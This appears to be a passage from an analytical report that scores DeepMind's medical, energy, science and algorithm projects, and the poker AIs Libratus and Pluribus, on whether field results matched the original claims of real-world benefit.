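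Researchers at the University of Michigan tested a reconstruction of the model on other stored records. They trained it on 278,813 VA hospital stays and tested it at the VA and on 165,359 stays at Michigan. It did worse for women in both places, which is not surprising because about 94% of the original patients were men. The University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* reports that updating the model with Michigan data improved its results at Michigan and narrowed the gap between the sexes there, but widened the gap at the VA. The team still found a difference after matching women from the two health systems, so they suspected that the VA's doctors treat men and women differently in ways that affect the records. If so, each hospital system may have to adjust such a model and then retest it.

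The predictor therefore stays at level 1, a result on stored data. The introduction to *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* (2026) cites a finding that most models of this kind still have not been tested under realistic conditions.

### The Moorfields eye-scan system

The eye project got further. Moorfields Eye Hospital in London handles more than 1,000 optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans a day, which are three-dimensional images of the back of the eye that take an expert to read. DeepMind's system used two neural networks. The first turned the scan into a map of the tissue and marked signs of disease, such as bleeding or fluid. The second used only that map to produce diagnoses and recommend how urgently the patient needed a referral. A doctor who doubted the recommendation could check the map to see whether the first network had interpreted the scan incorrectly.

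In August 2018, *Nature Medicine* published results showing that the system recommended referrals as accurately as leading specialists on stored scans covering more than 50 eye diseases. DeepMind said the technology "can be easily applied to different types of eye scanners", and so could spread around the world with relative ease. If clinical trials validated it, Moorfields could use it free for five years at all 30 of its hospitals and clinics, which see 300,000 patients a year.

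The offer depended on a successful trial, so it couldn't be broken until somebody ran one. In February 2024, Pearse Keane, the Moorfields eye specialist who co-led the project, told a conference of optometrists, "We got a lot of hype around that," but said that six years later the system was "not in real-world use", according to AOP's *Professor Pearse Keane on the transformative power of AI*.

### What HERMES found

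By then researchers had collected the data for HERMES, a publicly funded field test. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, including Keane, published the full results in December 2025 as *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals*.

Many British high-street optometrists now own OCT scanners and send people to hospital when a scan looks suspicious. Quite a few of those people don't need to go, or don't need to go urgently. HERMES randomly assigned 26 optometry practices either to refer patients as usual or to upload the scans so that a hospital specialist could decide on the referral within 48 hours. That part of the study tested human specialists working remotely. The researchers also ran DeepMind's system, by then named Octane, on scans from the practices and compared its recommendations with those of independent experts. The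 system's task was very close to the one DeepMind had described in 2018.

Octane couldn't process the scans of 48.5% of the 396 participants, which left 204. It supported scanners from two manufacturers, and 30% of the images from those scanners had an unsuitable size or format. DeepMind had said in its 2018 announcement that moving to other scanners would be easy. This is the clearest case where the results fell short of the announcement, because showing it requires no argument about medical judgment.

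For the 204 people whose scans it could process, the published percentages work out to these counts:

| | Experts: hospital needed | Experts: hospital not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Octane: refer | 163 | 28 |
| Octane: don't refer | 6 | 7 |

Octane identified 163 of the 169 people who needed a referral, a sensitivity of 96.4%. It correctly cleared only 7 of the 35 who didn't, a specificity of 20.0%. Because that group was so small, the specificity is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.4% to 36.9%. Even at the top of that range, Octane would refer more than 60% of the people who didn't need a referral.

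Octane's high sensitivity is less impressive than it looks. Its results matched the experts' judgement for 170 of the 204 people, while sending everybody to hospital would have matched it for 169.

Octane's judgments of urgency are more informative, since referring everybody doesn't show who should go first. Among people who needed a referral, Octane chose the wrong urgency for 14.8%, compared with 2.8% for human assessors. A second paper from the study, *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), reports that Octane caught 74% of the urgent cases and correctly classed 90% of the others as non-urgent. The figures were 74% and 80% for optometrists who referred as usual, and 96% and 99% for hospital specialists who reviewed scans remotely. These groups saw different patients, so small gaps mean little,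 but Octane's performance looks much closer to that of a decent optometrist than to that of the leading specialists it had matched in 2018.

In Octane's defence, it had only the scan, while the human assessors also had the patient's history and knew what the patient wanted. It also applied fixed rules about which findings call for a referral. When the researchers checked its referrals against those rules, all 191 were correct. So the 28 patients it referred "unnecessarily" did have findings that call for a hospital referral under the rules, but the experts thought these patients could safely stay out of hospital. Sharma and colleagues think this difference between clinical judgment and fixed rules probably explains much of the disagreement.

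If they are right, a hospital might fix much of the problem by rewriting the rules, which is a lot easier than training a new network. That wouldn't fix everything, because even by its own rules, Octane was wrong about 4 of the 13 people it would have kept out of hospital. DeepMind's 2018 claim was about referral decisions as good as an expert's, so a system that reads scans well but refers nearly everyone has not met it.

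The part of HERMES that relied on human specialists went well. Under the usual pathway, 24 of 38 patients referred as urgent were not urgent, compared with 1 of 27 when a specialist had looked at the scan first. Streams likewise helped hospitals by getting information to a specialist quickly, without AI.

AI can do this sort of filtering when the question is narrower. Insight's *AI OCT system cuts unnecessary diabetic eye referrals in clinical trial* describes another group's system, which looks for a single complication of diabetes. In a live test on 603 patients, the system had a sensitivity of 98.8% and a specificity of 90.7%, and a later randomised trial found that it substantially reduced unnecessary referrals. Octane, by contrast, had to handle dozens of diseases and whatever scanner the optometrist owned.

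### The breast-screening system

In January 2020, researchers from Google Health and DeepMind reported in *Nature* that their AI had raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer cancers than human readers on mammograms (breast X-rays) from almost 26,000 British women, according to AuntMinnie's *AI performs well in large-scale breast screening study*. The AI read stored images, so this was level 1.

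In Britain, two people read every mammogram. If they disagree, or at some clinics if either wants to recall the woman for more tests, the case goes to arbitration, where a panel makes the final decision. Google wanted its AI system to replace the second reader. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested an updated version on stored mammograms from 115,973 women. They counted every cancer found within 39 months, including many that no one had seen at the time. By this strict standard, the first human reader had caught 43.7% of cancers and the AI caught 54.1%, with nearly the same specificity.

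Then they connected the AI to 12 London screening sites for about two months in the winter of 2023–24, and it read 9,266 cases as they came in. Staff worked as normal because the study's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Can we use an artificial intelligence system to improve the quality* (2022), specified that the AI must not influence patients' care. The AI typically finished a case within 18 minutes of the scan, while the first human reader took about two days.

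The system also flagged far too many women for recall. In the first weeks, it flagged 11.3% at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The system gives each mammogram a score and flags those above a threshold that staff choose. The researchers had set the threshold using images from around 2016. Since then, clinics had bought newer X-ray machines, which raised the scores, and human readers had become more selective about whom to recall.

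The network separated cancers from healthy cases as reliably as it had on the stored images, so the researchers only had to raise the threshold. Recall rates fell to 6.7% at the first service and 10.0% at the second, against 4.7% for the human readers at both. The target was a gap of no more than two percentage points, which the first service just met and the second missed by 3.3 points.

A companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), examined what happens when the AI and people have to agree. Twenty-two readers arbitrated stored cases, some with a human second reader and some with the AI. The final decisions were about equally accurate with either. Using the AI cut ordinary readings by 46% but increased arbitrations by 22% at one centre and 142% at the other. Warren and colleagues estimate a net saving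 of around 40% in reading time.

Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. Before arbitration, a human paired with the AI flagged about a third of the cancers that would otherwise have surfaced later, roughly twice as many as two humans did. After arbitration, the share was under 9%, compared with under 6% for two humans. The panels of doctors overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. But in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the tumour's location, the AI had marked the wrong spot, so a panel that looked there and found nothing had good reason to overrule it.

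Google's descriptions of these results vary in strength. In *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* (O'Hare), an Imperial College London press article, a clinical director at Google calls the research the first rigorous test of "doctors and AI working alongside each other in a clinical setting". But nobody treating patients acted on the AI's output in the live test, and the arbitration panels were reading old cases. A week later, Google engineers Xi and Golden (2026) wrote more cautiously in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* that more work is needed to prove that the system is effective in practice.

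### Scoring DeepMind's projects

As with IBM, the level promised is what a reasonable reader would have expected, and the route starts from the AlphaGo win.

| Project | Level promised | Route | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams app | 3 | Money and reputation at most | 3, arguably 4 for cost; shut down from 2021 |
| AI alerts for kidney injury | 3 | New system by the same company | 1 |
| Moorfields eye scans | 4 | New system by the same company | 2, with a poor result |
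| Breast screening | 3 | New system by DeepMind and Google | 2, with a mixed result |

The two scores of 2 should not carry equal weight, because the systems did badly in their field tests in different ways. Octane failed on half the participants and referred nearly all the rest. The breast system kept its accuracy but had a badly set threshold, which clinics can monitor and correct, so it is the more likely of the two to end up in routine use.

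For eye scans, the field test was published seven years after the announcement based on stored data, and for breast screening it took six years. Someone scoring DeepMind at the start of 2021 would have put all three AI systems at level 1 and could not have told which one would struggle.

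## Checking the record: drugs, energy, materials and algorithms after AlphaGo

DeepMind never proposed to read eye scans with AlphaGo, but it did say that AlphaGo's methods would be useful in science. In May 2017 the program beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked Go player, and DeepMind then retired it from competition. Hassabis and Silver (2017), in *AlphaGo's next move*, wrote that the team would turn to general algorithms that "could one day help scientists" find new cures for diseases, dramatically reduce energy consumption, or invent revolutionary new materials. (Demis Hassabis is DeepMind's co-founder and then ran the company, and David Silver led the AlphaGo team.)

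The statement gives no date. The end of 2026, the same deadline as for the hospital projects, allows nine and a half years.

DeepMind was bolder that October, when it announced AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned without studying any human games. According to Nextgov's *DeepMind Has a Bigger Plan for Its Newest Go-Playing AI*, the company said the algorithm would suit a wide variety of problems "with minor modifications". Hassabis listed drug discovery, proteins, quantum chemistry and material design, and wondered whether there was a room-temperature superconductor to be found. DeepMind's claim was about the method, so it could turn out false even if the company solved every problem on the list by other means.

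Tim Salimans, a researcher at the rival lab OpenAI, told a reporter that AlphaGo Zero was "certainly not general enough to directly apply to these other problems" but might reasonably be a first step towards solving them.

### How AlphaGo learned

A Go program can't check every possible continuation, so it needs a sense of which moves deserve attention and who is winning. AlphaGo Zero got both from one neural network. Given a board, the network put a probability on each move and estimated the chance of victory. The program then searched ahead, spending most of its effort on the moves the network favoured, and played the move that the search had examined most. Because looking ahead usually improves on a first impression, DeepMind trained the network to imitate the search's choices and to predict who eventually won. The improved network then played against itself again, and so on for millions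 of games. (The 2016 version had started by copying human players.)

AlphaGo's method combines self-play, a learned evaluation, and search. It works because the rules of Go are exact and every game ends with a winner, so a computer can practise cheaply for as long as someone funds it, whereas drug trials can't be run that way.

### Cooling Google's data centres

Energy was the only field in the 2017 statement where DeepMind already had a result. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, July 2016) described a test in a working data centre. Operators switched the system's recommendations on and off, and cooling used 40% less energy with them on.

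According to the same announcement, DeepMind also cut energy overhead by 15%, a figure that is easy to misread. Overhead is the energy a building uses for everything except its computers. This overhead is reflected in power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use.

Suppose the computers use 100 units of energy and everything else uses 12, which was about Google's average at the time. Cutting the 12 by 15% saves 1.8 units, so the building's total falls from 112 to 110.2, or by about 1.6%. All three percentages describe the same result, and even the smallest is worth a lot of money to a company with Google's electricity bill.

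The claimed saving grew as people repeated it. Six months later, Hassabis, Suleyman and Legg (2017), in *DeepMind's work in 2016*, called it a 15% improvement in "the buildings' energy efficiency". By March 2017, Environment + Energy Leader's *DeepMind and National Grid in Talks to Use AI* (2017) reported a 15% cut in the data centres' electricity use. In the example above, that cut would be nearly 17 units, more than the whole overhead of 12.

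Hassabis and colleagues also credited the saving to "AlphaGo-like techniques", which gives AlphaGo too much credit. Google had collected readings such as temperatures and pump speeds from thousands of sensors. DeepMind trained one group of networks on those records to predict future PUE, and two more to predict temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system wouldn't recommend anything unsafe. Using a network to score possible settings does resemble AlphaGo's learned evaluation, but the system learned from the building's past operation rather than from self-play. TWIML AI's podcast newsletter *Google Uses Machine Learning to Cut Datacenter Power Usage* relays a report that Hassabis had compared the technique to DeepMind's earlier Atari-playing program instead. Google had also started using machine learning in its data centres two years before the announcement, well before AlphaGo's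 first victory.

The result held up. In 2018 DeepMind let a newer version control the cooling directly, with human operators able to take over, and reported average savings of around 30%. This is level 4, measured benefit in routine use, and one of the clearest cases of any of these companies delivering what it promised. The figures are Google's own, but Google pays the energy bill and so has little reason to fool itself about the savings.

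Evans and Gao had also planned to move beyond data centres "in the coming months", and suggested power plants and semiconductor factories. DeepMind doesn't seem to have published a result from either. It worked with Trane, a maker of air-conditioning equipment, on two commercial sites, and in 2022 the researchers reported live savings of about 9% at one and 13% at the other. These savings were measured against a professional control system, but were far below 40%. Each building needed its own model and safety limits. Gao had left by then to co-found Phaidra, a company that sells AI control for industrial cooling, so part of the transfer happened outside DeepMind.

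### The national grid, and wind

In March 2017 DeepMind was talking to National Grid, which then ran Britain's electricity system. Hassabis told the *Financial Times* that it would be amazing to save 10% of the country's energy use through optimisation, without new infrastructure.

Better grid operation was always unlikely to cut Britain's electricity use by 10%. A grid operator decides which power stations run and how much reserve to hold, but it doesn't control how much electricity customers use. Britain loses roughly 8% of its electricity in the wires, so even eliminating those losses would fall short. Better forecasts can usefully reduce the fuel that standby plants burn, but most of a 10% saving would have to come from customers.

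DeepMind said at the time that its talks with National Grid were at the earliest stage, with no concrete proposals, but IT Pro's *DeepMind discusses AI with the National Grid* said the data-centre technology "could soon be applied" to the grid. *Forbes* reported in 2019 that the talks had ended without a deal. Nothing public came of them, which is level 0. The National Energy System Operator, which now runs the system, has since turned to another part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Industrial News' *UK's NESO partners with Alphabet's Tapestry on Grand Optimiser project* describes a plan to improve the choice of which generators run. That project can't be credited to DeepMind or AlphaGo.

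DeepMind did better with wind. A wind farm's electricity is worth more if the owner can promise it to the grid in advance. *Machine learning can boost the value of wind energy* (Witherspoon and Fadrhonc, 2019) described applying machine learning to 700 megawatts of wind power that supplied Google. The system predicted output 36 hours ahead. According to *Google's DeepMind AI Can Predict Wind Farm Energy Output* (Reints, 2019), this let Google commit to deliveries up to a day in advance.

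Google estimated a gain in value of roughly 20% over making no advance commitments. Wind farms had used ordinary weather-based forecasts for years and could have made commitments with those too. The 20% therefore includes both the value of ordinary forecasting and whatever DeepMind's forecast added, and only the second part is evidence about AI. Calling it level 3 seems right.

In December 2025 DeepMind signed a new partnership with the British government. Its aims again included clean energy and new materials, according to *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government* (Kahn, 2025).

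### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested whether computers can predict it from the amino acid sequence alone. Every two years, the organisers give teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, then compare the predictions with the real shapes.

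CASP is an unusually good benchmark. Nobody can memorise the answers, because they aren't public yet, and the task is nearly the same as in real use, since a biologist with a new protein also has its sequence and wants to know its shape. CASP is therefore closer to a prospective study than to DeepMind's first test of its eye system, which used stored scans.

DeepMind's AlphaFold won the 2018 CASP contest for predicting protein structures. It accurately predicted the shapes of 24 of the 43 hardest protein segments, compared with 14 for the next best team. In 2020 a redesigned version, AlphaFold 2, reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100 across all targets. The organisers treat a score of about 90 as comparable with laboratory results. AlphaFold 2's typical error along the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, roughly the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best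 method.

AlphaFold 2 used hardly any of AlphaGo's method. It starts from a protein's sequence and looks up related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across species, they are probably close in the folded shape. A network built for the purpose combines such clues and outputs coordinates for every atom. DeepMind trained it on the roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had deposited in a public archive over half a century. Unlike AlphaGo, it used no self-play and no search tree. DeepMind did carry over money, skill at training large neural networks, and people, including Silver, who co-wrote the 2021 AlphaFold paper.

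The work on proteins, which Hassabis named as a target in October 2017, was a major success and earned him and his colleague John Jumper half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But the claim that AlphaGo Zero's algorithm would achieve this was wrong.

AlphaFold's predictions are also widely used. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have put more than 200 million predicted protein structures online for free, and DeepMind reports over three million users. Crystallographers routinely use the predictions to interpret their own data.

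Whether AlphaFold reaches level 4 depends on what counts as a benefit. DeepMind cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, which found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Busy and well-funded laboratories are probably quicker to take up new tools, so some of that gap would have existed anyway. In 2023, Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with laboratory data and found that even some predictions made with very high confidence were wrong in places, occasionally in details that matter for drug design. They recommend treating a prediction as a good hypothesis, which is still a large benefit to a researcher who didn't have one.

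Drug research offers one encouraging result. Early studies on stored data suggested that AlphaFold's predicted structures were poor guides to which molecules would bind to a protein. In 2024, Lyu and colleagues used computers to pick molecules for two receptors, working from either AlphaFold's structure or one determined by experiment, and then tested hundreds of them in the lab. Both kinds of structure produced working molecules about equally often. The tests on stored data had been too pessimistic, the opposite of what happened at Moorfields.

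### Isomorphic's dates for human trials

Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs within Alphabet in 2021 to turn molecules that bind to proteins into cures. According to Fortune (2025), the company helps drug makers such as Novartis and Eli Lilly with their programmes. It also designs its own drugs in areas such as cancer and immune disease, which it plans to license out after early trials.

At a Davos panel in January 2025, Hassabis said that Isomorphic would "hopefully" have "AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year", and added, "That's the plan". Bloomberg Law's *DeepMind's Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year* (2025) also reports that he wanted to shorten drug discovery from a decade or more to "weeks or months". That comparison leaves out the years spent on trials, as did the six-year figure attached to Deep Blue in 1997.

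Isomorphic Labs had not begun a clinical trial by the end of 2025. Back at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said the first trials would come by the end of that year, which Reuters reported as a delay in *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). But in May, according to Quartz (2026), he told Bloomberg that he "misspoke" in 2025 and had meant pre-clinical work (laboratory and animal studies done before human trials), which the company had begun.

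Even if the 2025 date was a misstatement, it should be scored as people understood it. "Clinical trials" has a fixed meaning in the industry, newspapers around the world reported the date in that sense, and the correction came more than a year later, after the date had passed. By that standard, Isomorphic missed the first date and has until December 31, 2026 to meet the second.

Benchmark success may not transfer to drug development. On November 17, Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion and announced "positive preclinical results" that were "setting the stage for clinical entry" (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) points out that the announcement included no data, no name for the first drug and no date for testing it in people. A trade journal article, *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*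 (Jensen, 2026), still describes the company as trying to get from AI models to medicines in the clinic.

Isomorphic's funding is weak evidence that its drugs work. The company has now raised $7.7 billion from investors, who are betting on future success. Lilly and Novartis, which know more than those investors about judging drug candidates, paid a combined $82.5 million upfront in 2024 and made the remaining payments depend on results. Novartis expanded its deal a year later, however, which is some evidence in Isomorphic's favor because Novartis had seen the work from the inside.

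Outsiders can inspect only another benchmark result. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs reported that its new drug design engine had more than doubled the accuracy of AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor to AlphaFold 2, on a hard test of predicting where a small molecule sits on a protein. On the cases least like its training data, the engine was right about half the time, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3. Its lead was smaller on familiar structures. This pattern is encouraging because new drug targets are often unfamiliar. However, the company is keeping its methods secret. Scientific American reported that Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda, wrote on X that nobody outside the company can say how much of the gain comes from private data obtained from drug companies.

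The claim of "new cures" is at level 1, a result on stored data. A trial starting this month would raise it only to level 2, because first trials mostly check whether a drug is safe, and about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market.

### GNoME's crystals

In November 2023 DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystals. It said about 380,000 of these were the most stable and so the best candidates to make, and it compared the overall discovery to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge.

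GNoME generates candidate crystals by swapping elements in known crystals or trying random arrangements of atoms, and a neural network estimates each candidate's energy. A low energy suggests that the crystal won't break down into other compounds. DeepMind ran a slower physics calculation on the promising candidates and used the results to retrain the network. This loop loosely resembles AlphaGo's, in which a network's quick estimates also guide a slower calculation and the network learns from the results. But the physics calculation is itself an approximation. It normally assumes a temperature of absolute zero and perfectly ordered atoms, and it doesn't show whether a chemist could make the crystal.

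In 2024, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined a sample of the list and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. They also objected to the word "materials", which chemists usually reserve for useful substances.

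DeepMind stood by the paper. Its best evidence was that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the 380,000 predicted crystals, or about 0.2%. This supports the stability predictions and is evidence against critics who call the whole list fantasy. It doesn't show that GNoME helped anyone discover a material, because those chemists had made their crystals without it.

A robotic laboratory at Berkeley came closer to a field test. In a companion paper, its team reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The team had chosen the targets with the help of computed data, including DeepMind's. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the X-ray patterns and concluded that the robot had made no new materials. In many cases the software had probably mistaken a known compound with disordered atoms for a new one with ordered atoms. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley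 work, replied that a human expert could analyse the samples more carefully, and that the purpose had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. His reply is a fair defence of the robot, but it offers little support for GNoME's predictions.

GNoME gets level 1, and whether it reaches level 2 is disputed. Nobody has announced a room-temperature superconductor from it. A list of candidates falls short of the promised "revolutionary new materials", but it could still prove valuable in ten years, particularly if better filters remove the candidates that can't exist.

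### MuZero, AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve

AlphaGo's method did carry over to problems that Hassabis and Silver hadn't mentioned in May 2017, all of them inside computers. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. The next version, MuZero, learned without being given the rules, by building its own model of what would happen after each move and using it to search ahead.

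DeepMind then applied MuZero to video compression at YouTube. Compression software has to decide how much detail to keep in each frame, and keeping too much early on leaves less data for later frames. This makes the task a sequence of decisions under a limit, somewhat like a game. There is no opponent, so DeepMind compared MuZero's results with its own earlier attempts and counted an improvement as a win. In the research tests, videos were 6.28% smaller on average at the same quality. On part of YouTube's live traffic, the reduction was about 4%. Losing about a third of the gain between test and use is a small drop compared with other cases in this record, and a 4% reduction is still a lot of data at YouTube's scale.

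AlphaTensor (2022) treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, as a single-player game. Multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications by the school method and 49 by a method known since 1969. AlphaTensor found a way to do it with 47, but only in a special arithmetic where one plus one equals zero. Its more practical result was a set of algorithms tuned to particular chips, which multiplied large matrices 10 to 20% faster than the usual algorithms. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer used a different search method to beat another of its records, reducing the count for 5 by 5 matrices from 96 multiplications to 95. There seems to be no public evidence that the chip-specific algorithms went into regular use.

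AlphaDev (2023) treated writing low-level computer instructions as a game, with points for programs that were correct and fast, and found shorter routines for sorting lists of three to five items. The routines went straight into a standard library for the language C++, which a great deal of software relies on. DeepMind reported speed-ups of up to 70% for short lists and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000 items. The gain is much smaller for long lists because a long sort spends only part of its time on tiny lists. In the best-known case, AlphaDev saved one instruction out of 18, and Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, soon got the chatbot model GPT-4 to suggest removing the same one.

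AlphaEvolve (2025) more or less followed that hint. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Self-play is gone, along with AlphaGo's kind of network. One of its programs assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and had been recovering 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity for over a year when DeepMind announced it. Another made a core step in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. (It has also produced results in research mathematics.)

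These improvements are small percentages of very large quantities, and none of them required regulatory approval, trials on patients or a new building. Google could test each one on its own machines and see within hours whether it worked.

### Scoring the projects

DeepMind announced the algorithm projects only once they had results, so it had not promised a level of performance to check them against. The results are evidence about how well the method transfers to other domains, but they don't count as kept promises.

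| Project | Level promised | Route from AlphaGo | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre cooling | 3 | New system by the same company | 4 |
| National grid | 3, though only in talks | None | 0 |
| Wind forecasts | 3 | New system by the same company | 3 |
| Protein shapes (AlphaFold) | 3 | New system by the same company | 3, with a good case for 4 |
| New medicines (Isomorphic) | 4 | New system by a sister company | 1 |
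| New materials (GNoME) | 3 | New system by the same company | 1, with a disputed 2 |
| Video compression (MuZero) | None | Method retrained | 4 |
| Matrix multiplication (AlphaTensor) | None | Method retrained | 1 |
| Sorting (AlphaDev) | None | Method retrained | 3, arguably 4 |
| Google's own software (AlphaEvolve) | None | New system by the same company | 4 |

Almost every lab builds a new system for the task at hand, so doing so is weak evidence that the system will work in a real domain. AlphaFold and the cooling system were built this way and succeeded. GNoME was also built for its task, and so were Isomorphic's engine and all three of DeepMind's hospital AIs, none of which has got past a field test. AlphaGo's own method was retrained in three cases and ended up in daily use in two of them.

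A better explanation is how cheaply and accurately the lab could check an answer. It could measure the size of a video file, the speed of a sorting routine and the electricity used by Google's data centres. AlphaFold had 170,000 known protein structures to learn from and a blind contest every two years to test its predictions. GNoME had only an approximate calculation to check its materials, and Isomorphic has to wait for results in humans. AlphaFold is a partial exception because its checks were expensive, and biologists had spent fifty years and a great deal of public money producing them before DeepMind began.

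Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the field, came close to this view in *DeepMind's Losses and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He argued that deep reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind AlphaGo, could be trusted only in well-controlled settings with few surprises, and that it might not work for problems like cancer and clean energy. The method's later successes in compression and sorting were in such well-controlled settings. Marcus underrated what DeepMind would do with other techniques, although he allowed that the lab might be well placed to change direction. It had already done so, since the first AlphaFold had won CASP eight months earlier.

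Salimans was right to dispute Hassabis's narrower claim from October 2017 that AlphaGo Zero's algorithm would need only minor modifications. That algorithm did not produce the main result in any of the four fields Hassabis listed. Even in quantum chemistry, where DeepMind published a well-regarded method in 2021, it trained a network on reference data without self-play.

A group of able people with a rich owner did carry over to AlphaFold, but Jumper and two other AlphaFold veterans, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, had left by August 2026 (Nolan, 2026). AlphaFold is therefore now somewhat weaker evidence about what DeepMind will do next.

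## Checking the record: systems for poker, Dota, StarCraft and Diplomacy

Chess and Go players can see the whole board, but people in a business deal or a war rarely have all the relevant information. Between 2017 and 2022, AI systems beat strong human players at four games with hidden information: poker, the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. The systems' makers argued that these games are closer to real life than chess and Go are, which should make transfer easier.

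They also promised less than IBM had. They mostly said that a method "could" help in some field, without naming a product, customer or date.

### Libratus and Pluribus

In January 2017, the program Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four of the world's best professionals and finished 1,766,250 chips ahead. Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown built it at Carnegie Mellon University. Two years later, with Facebook, they built Pluribus, which beat professionals at the six-player game and cost less than $150 in computing to train.

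Both programs learned by self-play, as AlphaGo Zero had. After a practice hand, each program calculated how much better or worse the alternatives to its decisions would have done. An action's regret is the running total of these differences. In the simplest version of the method, the program picks actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If calling has a regret of 300, raising 100 and folding minus 50, it calls 75% of the time, raises 25% of the time and never folds. During a real game, each program also searched for a better strategy for the hand it was playing.

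Poker, like Go, has exact rules and a clear result. Haggling over a car is harder to set up for self-play because someone would first have to write down everything the seller might do and what each outcome is worth to both sides.

In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, the head of its computer science department said that negotiation, military strategy, cybersecurity and medical treatment planning "could all benefit", and imagined a smartphone that would "someday" get its owner the best price on a new car. *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning*, a paper on the poker system Libratus, listed eleven fields of "potential applicability", including political campaigns.

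Facebook AI (2019) was more careful about Pluribus. It suggested that fraud prevention, cybersecurity and taking action on harmful content "can potentially be modeled" as games of this kind, but warned that the approach might fail where players can communicate and collude. Fraudsters and negotiators can do so in ways that poker players mostly can't.

### Where the poker methods went

Facebook AI also reported that two companies founded by Sandholm held exclusive licences to his laboratory's technology and were already applying it. Strategic Machine was using it in poker, gaming, business and medicine, and Strategy Robot in defence and intelligence.

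The best-documented applications are in defence. Mönch's *Poker Robot Implementing Defense Innovation Unit Programme* reported a $10 million Pentagon contract, awarded in August 2018, to study how the algorithms might improve military simulations. HigherGov's contract entry *FA864921C0006* shows a further $2.7 million from the Air Force for research between December 2020 and August 2022. According to the same entry, Strategy Robot had been working on a planning problem for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff since November 2018.

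Those contracts paid for research, and the records don't show whether any planner used the results. A speaker biography for Sandholm's January 2025 talk, *The State of Representing and Solving Imperfect-Information Games*, credits Strategy Robot with "multiple successful products for defense applications". Outsiders can't check that claim, but it may well be true. The Air Force hired the company after it had already worked for the Joint Chiefs, which is mildly encouraging, and armed forces have good reasons not to publish their planning tools.

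The Pentagon was still seeking this kind of software in 2026. Sweetspot's *Game-Theoretic AI for Robust Course of Action (COA) Generation and Wargaming* (2026) lists a call, posted in May, for a planning engine that learns by playing both sides of a simulated conflict and outperforms expert planners. What appears to be the same call, on G2Xchange, describes current planning as slow and labour-intensive. The system must run on ordinary processors and can't be one big neural network, and Pluribus fits that description. The call suggests that such tools are not yet in general use. But officials sometimes write a call with a known supplier in mind, so it could also mean that Strategy Robot's work had impressed someone.

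Sandholm proposed the medical application in 2015, before the poker win. In *Steering Evolution Strategically*, he described what he called the "wild idea" of treating a disease as an opponent in a game. A doctor would plan several moves ahead and lure the disease into traps, since evolution can't look ahead.

Six years later, Schmucker, Farina, Sandholm and colleagues searched for better mixtures of seven cancer drugs (*Combination treatment optimization using a pan-cancer pathway model*, 2021), using a simulation of cancer cells that earlier researchers had fitted to laboratory data from 120 cell lines. Some mixtures did better in the simulation than conventional approaches, at lower doses. But the search method was unrelated to poker. It was an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many mixtures, keeps the best and then samples near them. Schmucker and colleagues wrote that the algorithms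 for exploiting a short-sighted opponent "have not yet been applied to biological settings".

Sandholm's large medical success did not come from his poker work. His algorithms match kidney donors with patients across the United States, according to the Alfred Kordelin Foundation's *Professor Tuomas Sandholm Develops AI That Saves Lives*. They began doing so in 2010, seven years before Libratus's first win.

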